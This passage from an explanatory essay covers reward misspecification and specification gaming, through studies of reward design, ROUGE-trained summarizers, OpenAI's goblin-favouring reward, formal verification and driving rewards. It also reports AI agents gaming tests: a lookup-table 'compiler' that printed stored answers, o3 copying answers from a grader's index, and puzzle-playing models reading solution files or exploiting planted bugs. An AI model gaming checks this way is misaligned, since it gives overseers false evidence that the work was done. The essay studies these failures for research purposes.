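Most designers choose their rewards by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theorem. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward and watched them work. Seventeen were PhD students, and all of them had used reinforcement learning in research, done research on it or passed a course that covered it in depth. Those whose agents ranked in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

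The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. (The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the rest had a 4 × 4 one.) An agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

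Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards: for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A correct reward was easy to write down: 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Any of the available algorithms could learn from this reward, so nobody needed to shape it, but 97 per cent of the participants shaped their rewards anyway.

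Fifty-three per cent of the participants ended up with a reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best behaviour under each participant's reward and comparing its performance with that of the best behaviour under the correct reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed this check, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

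One participant chose rewards of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1.0 for being neither. These numbers look sensible, and they work when the food is close to the water. On the small grid, the two can be as little as 3 steps apart. A successful trip might then consist of 3 steps to the food at 0.5 each, about 10 steps of eating at 1.0 each before thirst sets in, and 3 steps back at −0.05 each. That comes to 11.35 points in 16 steps, or about 0.7 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry but never thirsty, so it gets 0.5 per step, which is less than it would get by making the trip.

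When food and water are in opposite corners, they can be 9 steps apart. The same calculation then gives 14.05 points in 28 steps, or 0.5 per step, which is no better than staying at the water. This assumes the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, which happens only about 4 times in 10. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water, which leaves the agent hungry for the whole episode with a score of 0 on the real task.

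Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to how people think about rewards. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time, though the algorithm maximizes that total. The bicycle's reward had the same flaw. Riding towards the goal is better than riding away from it, and the problem appears only when one adds up the rewards over a lap.

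Trial and error did not reliably catch these mistakes, partly because a trial tests a reward together with a particular algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions using the same algorithm twice, changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

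The bonus partly excuses that last figure, because it depended on how each reward performed with the participant's own choice of algorithm and settings. It was reasonable to submit a reward tuned to that choice. The 53 per cent is harder to excuse, although it comes from a single artificial task, and people with more than an hour might do better. It is striking because the task had only two requirements and the participants had only four numbers to choose. The task also had a true measure of success, so Booth and colleagues could tell the good rewards from the bad. As they point out, writing down such a measure is often hard.

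### Goals that no program can measure

Even a goal as simple as stacking two bricks can be hard to measure outside a simulation. The simulator gives Popov and colleagues' program the exact positions of both bricks, but a real robot would probably need extra equipment to measure them. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for robots that learn from camera images and must also work out their reward from those images. Designers can build a vision system by hand, which partly defeats the purpose of learning from images, or fill the robot's surroundings with sensors.

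More sensors would not help measure some goals, such as writing a good summary of a news article. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the person wrote "The council rejected the plan on Monday". The summary "The council approved the plan on Monday" matches six of the seven words but means the opposite. "Councillors voted down the proposal" is correct but matches only "the".

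In 2017 Romain Paulus and two colleagues at Salesforce used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer directly on this kind of overlap. It scored higher on overlap than their other versions, but human readers found its summaries the least readable. The summaries often had a string of short, cut-off sentences towards the end. When the researchers combined the overlap reward with ordinary training on human-written summaries, overlap fell slightly and the summaries became the most readable of all. Word overlap may be a fair way to compare systems not trained to increase it, because a system that has learned to write like people will tend to use the same words they do. But a system trained to increase overlap can also do so in ways that make the text worse.

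Paulus and his colleagues discovered the problem because they asked people to read the summaries. Developers now often use rewards learned from human judgements, which can cover qualities, such as tone, that word counts don't measure. But any reward for style may favour something its designers did not intend, and they may not notice for months.

This happened at OpenAI, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). One of the personalities ChatGPT offered users, "Nerdy", was supposed to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about knowledge, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for answering in this style. The reward turned out to favour metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

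The first clear signs came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. Nobody found this especially alarming, but after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI checked which responses mentioned goblins. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up roughly 80 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

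The habit also spread beyond Nerdy. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI thinks the style carried over to other answers and a feedback loop strengthened it. In this loop, some of the answers that scored well contained creatures, later training reused model-written answers, and the models then produced creatures more readily.

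This is a mild case of specification gaming, and an unusual one because a single goblin does no harm and may even improve an answer, but there were too many of them. A grader that scores one answer at a time cannot penalize a joke for appearing in thousands of others, so a reward can be roughly right about each answer and still produce a tiresome model. That may also be why the habit was hard to notice. OpenAI says it crept in subtly, whereas other faults show up as a sudden drop in a test score or a spike in a training measurement.

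OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, quoted in Willison (2026), never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. The exception is necessary because users sometimes ask about these animals, but it requires the model to judge what is relevant. OpenAI had to make similar judgements when it searched GPT-5.5's training data for other overused creatures, and it concluded that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

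## Task complexity: does a harder task have a harder specification?

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people a grid task with only two requirements, food and water, and about half of the resulting rewards were wrong. We might expect worse results on harder tasks. A task can be hard because it is difficult to carry out, has many separate requirements or takes a long time. Only the number of requirements counts as task complexity.

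A task's difficulty, length and number of requirements vary independently. Adding up 10,000 receipts takes a long time, but it is easy and has a single requirement, a correct total. Tidying a room is easy and fairly quick, but it has dozens of requirements. A theorem may take centuries to prove even though its specification fits on one line.

### A very hard task with a very short specification

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* greater than 2. A prize offered in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete version of the proof that a computer can check, in 2026.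 It took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof.

Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to know the proof succeeds. The specification consists of the theorem's statement, the rules of logic that Lean enforces, and the axioms a proof may assume. If a prover could add axioms freely, it could assume Fermat's theorem and finish in one line, so it matters that Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

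The statement must also be right. Suppose somebody wrote by mistake that for every *n* greater than 2 there are positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This looks similar to Fermat's Last Theorem, but setting all three numbers to 1 proves it, because 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Lean would accept that proof even though it proves the wrong theorem. Anthropic guarded against this by using a program to confirm that Claude's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

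Fermat's theorem is an easy case because its statement needs only whole numbers and powers. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in its project went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Checking by eye that a formal statement has the intended meaning is manageable for a theorem of a few lines, but for a full cryptographic protocol it can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. Even so, checking the statement was much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

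### What a proof about software covers

Proofs can cover programs as well as theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and check for crashes. An automatic process turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash. The proofs come to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

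This is a far stronger guarantee than a test can give, since a test covers only the inputs tried, but it covers only one requirement. A library for reading dates could get every date wrong without crashing. A library that did nothing would also satisfy the statement, much like GenProg's empty list. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger inputs or any parts of the library that the fuzz test never calls.

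Absence of crashes was presumably a convenient requirement because it applies to all the libraries and the fuzz tests already expressed it. Nobody had to write a separate description of what each of the 123 libraries is for. A proof can use a fuller description when one exists. In the same project, for example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard.

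Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and to the choice of model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence from the 123 libraries supports it.

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains how TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time, can express the property that at most one of several traffic lights is green at any time. Lights that stay red forever have this property. If each light must also eventually turn green, a light that does so only once still passes. Requiring each light always to turn green again later rules that out, but still allows a driver to wait a week. Proving any of these versions might be easy, but finding the right one is hard, as it was with sorting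 a list.

### Tidying a room and driving a car

Most ten-year-olds can tidy a room, but it is hard to write down what they do. A robot rewarded for a clear floor can push everything into the wardrobe. If it is rewarded for putting objects in their usual places, somebody has to list the places, and the list won't cover a half-finished jigsaw or a crumpled piece of paper with a phone number on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that an outcome the reward omits has no effect on the reward. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box, for example, loses nothing by breaking a vase in its path.

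Driving is harder to do than tidying and has many requirements. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside. They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the original researchers. Their review provides rare evidence of what specialists write when they specify a complicated task.

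One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation.

This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a complete trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and a crash loses 10. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 10 = 40 points, while a parked car gets 0. Raising the penalty to 60 gives the crashed car −10, which correctly ranks it below the parked one. But one successful trip still offsets ten such crashes. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car averages more than 6 kilometres per crash. To raise that threshold to 500,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 5 million points.

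The two rewards that ranked the crash below the parked car failed this second kind of check. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

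Light penalties for crashing have a reasonable defence. Under a heavy penalty, a learner that crashes constantly may find that it is safest never to move, and so never learn to drive. To the extent that this explains the low penalties, the designers were trying to make the task learnable and had not misjudged how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. Thirteen of the 19 publications also added shaping rewards, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

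Single requirements were hard to express too. Knox and colleagues' first attempt at a reward for progress was the fraction of the route completed. That measure gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

The review therefore suggests that more requirements make a specification harder in two ways. Each requirement needs its own measure, and the designer has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Eight measures added together need seven exchange rates, for example between minutes and litres of fuel. All eight teams that described their process had set such numbers by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, as government agencies already do for small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department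 of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per life saved.

But the review has no simpler tasks for comparison. The crash calculation involves only two of the eight requirements, progress and collisions, and the experts in the grid experiment often failed with two requirements as well. So the driving rewards show that specialists make serious mistakes on a complex task, but we can't tell from them how quickly mistakes increase as requirements are added to a simple one.

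### Larger programs and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 programming tasks to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The researchers' own solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines of code, for a parser for the data format JSON, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel. The agents received a written description of each program and a set of visible tests, and could revise their code repeatedly to pass more of the tests.

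Each visible test covers one feature. A second, held-out set of tests, which the agents never see, combines features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The written description requires such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

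The agents generally passed nearly all of the visible tests, and the gap grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

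Some of this gap is certainly due to gaming. One agent, asked for a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real 7,900-line compiler, but it passed only 53 per cent of the visible tests, so the search procedure chose the table.

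Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate. A conscientious programmer who ran out of time would leave a similar gap between the two scores, because people often build the parts first and connect them afterwards. Measuring the gap can also miss a complete failure, since a program that passes no tests of either kind has a gap of zero.

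Two features of the design make unfinished work more likely on the large tasks. First, an agent had at most 10 minutes for each round of coding, or 20 for compilers, so a kernel got no more time per round than a JSON parser. Second, the large tasks had almost the same number of visible tests as the small ones. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 53 tests, or roughly one for every 100 lines of the reference solution, while tasks over 25,000 lines averaged 54, or roughly one for every 840. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how thinly the tests covered the larger programs.

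Thin test coverage seems to explain only part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, as one would expect if the agent could do the work but had no incentive to. But the gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that some of the combinations were simply difficult to get right.

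A different compiler is a better example of a missing requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using an established suite of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests on it, it passed 97.8 per cent of those for single features and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well, even complicated ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The established suite contained only valid programs, so it had never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. Unlike the databases, which were unfinished, the compiler met its specification, but the specification lacked a requirement that most C programmers take for granted.

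### Harder work with the same shortcuts

SpecBench changes difficulty, length and the number of requirements together. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, comes closer to changing difficulty alone. The benchmark has four kinds of six-step task, such as searching system logs or making a program run faster. The model works in a set of folders with ordinary programming tools. Thaman deliberately left some opportunities to cheat, like those often found in real test environments, and recorded whether each of 13 models used them. A model's *hack rate* is the share of its attempts in which it uses such an opportunity.

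One step asks for certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Finding them honestly takes about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two commands to list the folder's contents and copy the answers from an index meant for the grader.

Each step also has a hard version, with two to ten times as much data, less time and memory, and more misleading files. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 commands on the hard versions, against 12 on the standard ones. According to Thaman, the same shortcuts were available in both. All 13 models had a higher hack rate on the hard versions, with o3 rising from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions but cheated in 1.8 per cent of attempts on the hard ones.

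The small increases mean little individually, as Thaman acknowledges, and the case depends on all 13 models moving in the same direction. The hard versions also add some requirements as well as more honest work, because they have stricter rules about answer format and additional hidden checks. The extra misleading files may also give models more chances to open something that counts as cheating. The comparison is still much better controlled than one between a JSON parser and a kernel, because the job is the same in both versions.

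Thaman also linked steps into chains of up to seven, in which each step needs the results of earlier ones. Longer chains had higher hack rates, but some increase is expected because they give a system more opportunities to cheat. A system with a 2 per cent chance of cheating at every step would cheat at least once in about 4 per cent of two-step chains and 10 per cent of five-step chains.

That calculation predicts a smooth rise, but the actual rates rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. In all four kinds of work, step five is the first whose result the agent can't check. Until then, it can confirm that a file has the right format or that the counts agree. At step five, the grader uses something hidden, such as data the agent has never seen. Thaman thinks shortcuts become more attractive once the agent can no longer tell whether honest work has succeeded.

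This explanation is plausible, but step five may also be harder in other ways, and there were only five chains of each length per model. Thaman also built easier chains from small exercises, such as comparing version numbers, which help to separate length from difficulty. At five steps, their average hack rate was 2.3 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for the main tasks, so length is not the only thing that affects the hack rate.

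### Games whose rules stay the same

A designer can make a game harder without changing what counts as success. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with three puzzles in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. In Wordle, where the player has to guess a five-letter word, they reduced the number of guesses from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They increased the stack from three disks to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. In the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles back into order, they started from a more thoroughly shuffled board.

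The model could also look through a set of files, where Roth and colleagues had planted two exploits. One file contained the solution, and another contained the game's program, with a bug that a careful reader could find. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the program allowed a larger disk on top of a smaller one. Because the researchers had planted the exploits, their software could automatically detect when a model used one.

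One study tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each combination, or 750 in all. In most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily as the puzzle got harder. In a Wordle game that allowed two guesses, one model read the program and noticed that it filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. The model planned to exploit this, but then found the file with the answer and used that instead.

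With only ten runs, the measured rate for a model that cheats half the time has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the consistent direction of the results is more informative than any single figure. Some of these cases are also arguably not cheating. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model was only exploring, and the ordinary instructions mentioned the files without forbidding the models to read them. When Roth and colleagues told the models not to exploit bugs or shortcuts, hack rates fell for all five, though not to zero, which suggests that some of the behaviour came from uncertainty about what was allowed.

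They also made the exploit harder instead of the puzzle. In Wordle, they hid the solution file in deeper folders and finally encrypted it, with the key in another folder. The models accessed the answer less often as it became harder to reach.

In another experiment, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often played several games before using the solution file for the first time, but after that they nearly always used it again. A long task may therefore be riskier than you would expect from its number of steps, because a system that finds an exploit halfway through can keep using it until the end.

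### Why difficulty matters

The Tower of Hanoi has the same rules and definition of success with seven disks as with three. Its specification did not get harder to write, so the higher hack rate must have another cause. The exploit probably became more attractive compared with playing honestly. Suppose honest play wins 9 games in 10 on the easy level and 3 in 10 on the hard level, while a shortcut wins 6 in 10 on both. A system that takes whichever route is more likely to win will play honestly on the easy level and cheat on the hard one. Making the shortcut harder should reduce cheating, as it did with the encrypted file.

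Thaman explains the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* results in much the same way. The explanation may also apply to some of SpecBench, where a table of answers was easier to produce than a C compiler.

Difficulty does not produce exploits by itself, however. Few tasks are harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean leaves almost no way to get a proof accepted without proving the statement. A system can also exploit an easy task, as the boat in CoastRunners shows.

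Most of the experimental evidence therefore concerns how difficult a task is to carry out, and some concerns length. There is much less evidence on whether specifications get harder to write as requirements accumulate. The driving rewards and the compiler that accepted invalid programs are good reasons to think they do, but neither comes from a comparison in which only the number of requirements changed. One could run such an experiment by asking one group of designers to write a reward for a robot that carries a mug of tea across a room. A second group's reward would also have to cover not spilling the tea, and a third group's would have to cover both that and not waking a baby.

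The distinction matters because the remedies are different. If an agent cheats because the honest work is too hard, its developers can remove the shortcut, give it more time or divide the job into smaller parts. None of this would have helped with the C compiler, where someone needed to think of testing it on invalid programs.

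## Environment richness: how many ways there are to earn the score

Sorting a list shows how environment richness differs from task complexity. A pupil with only pencil and paper has little choice but to sort the numbers. A program on a computer that holds the checker and its file of answers can instead copy the answer, replace it with one that is easier to produce, or change the checker to accept anything. The task has the same two requirements in both settings, but the computer is the richer environment because it offers more ways to earn the score.

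Nobody can list every way to earn the score in a realistic environment, so richness is hard to measure directly. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers found a way they hadn't known about, and from experiments that add or remove ways to earn the score while keeping the task the same.

### Creatures that exploited simulated physics

Simulators are good examples because the tasks are often simple, such as moving fast or stopping gently, while the simulator is a large piece of software with errors. Lehman and colleagues describe several cases in which evolutionary search found these errors before the researchers did.

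In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, that could swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps using the Euler method, a simple rule that treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when something moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

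A weight on a spring shows where such energy can come from. Without friction, a real spring would keep the same energy forever. In a simulation that uses the simplest version of the Euler method, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω*h*)², where *h* is the step length and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ω*h* is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01 per cent per step, which hardly anyone would notice. If the weight oscillates 50 times as fast, ω*h* is 0.5 and the energy grows by 25 per cent per step.

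Sims had a different problem with creatures on land. He rewarded them for their average speed, and they evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over. A real tower also picks up speed as it falls, so the fault was in the score. The swimmers, by contrast, relied on faulty physics and would have gone nowhere in a real pool.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator based the length of its time steps on the number of cells, with longer steps for smaller robots. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and corrected the error with a strong upward push. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers had to increase the damping on contact with the ground, raise the minimum size and change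 the rule for time steps. Because a robot's body determined the time step, evolution could change what the researchers had presumably thought of as a technical setting.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on the two drums that hold the cable. A good solution stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could store only numbers up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after 999,999. An enormous force could therefore count as zero and earn a perfect score.

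### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 for straying too far from the play area, but the reward did not depend directly on what they did with the boxes or ramps.

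At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games after that, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the final stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents could propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground, and any box they held moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

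Riding the box is physically absurd, but it is closer to a welcome surprise than to specification gaming, because the seekers did find the hiders, which is what the reward was for. Someone who hoped to transfer the seekers' skills to real robots would disagree.

When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less during training, fewer of the six stages appeared, and some of the strategies were less sophisticated. This suggests that varied surroundings lead to more strategies, although a fixed layout may still have allowed the same ones. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeats the game with one hider and one seeker, using a pretrained agent that sees only rendered images and can reflect on earlier attempts. The agent quickly developed tool use and counter-strategies similar to those Baker and colleagues reported in 2019.

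### "That was only a bug"

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the simulator cases are relevant to real-world tasks, even though the researchers fixed the bugs and real physics doesn't have them. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the underlying problem was the designer's false assumption about how the simulator worked. People also make such assumptions about the real world, often about details that never occurred to them. For example, the designer of a system that directs traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes.

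One of Lehman and colleagues' cases supports this view because it involved no bug. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which foods were poisonous. They changed which foods were poisonous every generation, so that a network would have to learn them afresh. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the food looked like. The researchers had always alternated edible and poisonous items, wrongly assuming that the order didn't matter, so a network could get everything right by eating every other item. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

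Krakovna and colleagues' reply shows that these failures can happen outside simulators, but not that they are equally common there. Real water, for example, does not give free energy to creatures that twitch. But the objection is much weaker for agents that work on computers, because they work among files, servers and other programs, all of which people wrote and any of which may contain mistakes. It is also harder to undo what an agent has done to somebody's server than to fix a simulator and start again.

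### Do checks fall behind as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that even if designers check more things in richer environments, the checks will fall behind as agents get more tools, such as a web browser, a database and an email account.

In Wang and Huang's model, a task has *N* requirements, the evaluation covers only *K* of them, and the agent divides a limited amount of effort among all *N*. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent. Suppose two requirements are equally important, only one is checked, and λ is 0.5. If the score gives the checked requirement its proper weight of 1, the agent does too, but it gives the unchecked one a weight of only 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent's best split of effort is then 80 to 20,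 while the designer's is 50 to 50. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unchecked requirement, and the overall result is always worse than it could have been.

They then add tools. Each tool brings at least one requirement, that the agent use it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact brings at least one more, for example that the agent not email out private records it found in the database. With *T* tools, the number of requirements is therefore at least

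*N* = *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2,

where *T*(*T* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs and α is the share of pairs whose interaction matters. These requirements come from the tools, even if the request itself stays the same, and each one that nobody checks is a possible route to the score.

Suppose every pair of tools matters, so α = 1, and the designers run five checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are 10 + 45 = 55 requirements and 50 checks, so the checks cover 91 per cent of the requirements. With 100 tools, there are 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 requirements and 500 checks, which cover only 10 per cent. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They think the number of checks will nearly always grow this slowly, because adding a tool takes little work, while testing it with every existing tool takes more work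 each time.

The result depends on α staying the same as tools are added. If only a tenth of the pairs matter, 100 tools bring 595 requirements, and 500 checks still cover 84 per cent of them. Coverage would still collapse eventually if α stayed at a tenth, but α might fall as the number of tools grows. If no tool interacts with more than six others, 100 tools have at most 300 interacting pairs and at most 400 requirements, and five checks per tool are enough however many tools there are. Wang and Huang rule out an α of zero, since there would then be no point in combining tools, but α can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

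Whether requirements grow as fast as Wang and Huang expect depends largely on how well the parts of a system stay separate. Good engineers try to keep them separate, but an agent that can write programs may be able to connect almost any two tools. The formula also leaves out problems that need three or more tools.

Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a single judgement of the whole result could cover every interaction at once, and reply that one score is one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the grader, so *K* is only 1. This seems mistaken, because a single number can depend on many requirements. Comparing a list with its correctly sorted version gives one yes or no, but it detects missing items, changed values and wrong order. Lean's check of a proof also gives a single yes or no, which depends on every step. The agent in Wang and Huang's own model maximizes one weighted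 sum, which they treat as covering *K* requirements.

An overall score has other weaknesses. It depends on the grader noticing every violation, and a good result on one requirement can hide a bad one on another. Comparing lists would also not reveal that a program had copied the answer file. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification may cover everything, but think this is unrealistic for AI in general. Their argument is a good reason to worry about agents that can combine many tools freely, but it doesn't prove that checks must fall behind. They report no experiments but suggest a useful one, in which researchers give the same model more and more tools and measure how well it meets the unscored requirements.

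### One wrong route is enough

A system can also go wrong in a very small environment. Çağatan and Zhao used a text version of the boat race in which the agent can only move up, down, left or right, for at most 50 steps. GPT-5-mini shuttled between two cells and had an average hidden score of 12.66, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and averaged 48.42.

GPT-5-mini was already a doubtful case of gaming, and because its instructions mentioned neither the goal nor the reward, it may not have known what to do. Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal on a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. When they told it to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its visible reward from −19.94 to 6.82. Not knowing the goal explained much of this model's failure, but even with the goal stated, it scored less than half as much as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had to work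 out the goal for itself. The test doesn't show how much stating the goal would have helped GPT-5-mini.

Their training experiments are more convincing. They trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, and all four ended up going back and forth over a single arrow tile. In the two largest, the visible reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned a visible reward of 24.07 with proper laps, so the loop scored almost as high as racing. A model that had found the loop had little to gain from trying anything else, and these models never discovered the laps.

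The trap is more obvious in another of the small worlds, where the agent is supposed to water tomato plants but can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini's visible reward there averaged 13.26, against a hidden score of 3.41. So one unintended route is enough for a system to fail, if the system finds it and it gives enough reward.

### What happens when designers remove routes

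Thaman provides the best evidence that the number of routes to the score matters, because he changed the routes while keeping the models and the work the same. Starting from his benchmark's ordinary setup, he removed files the task didn't require, protected the grader and made it stricter about the form of answers, verified intermediate steps, and added random details that make intermediate results harder to fake.

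Together, these changes cut the average hack rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. Models completed 82.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 83.2 per cent before. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the models had not needed the shortcuts to do the work.

| Change | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random details | 5.2% |
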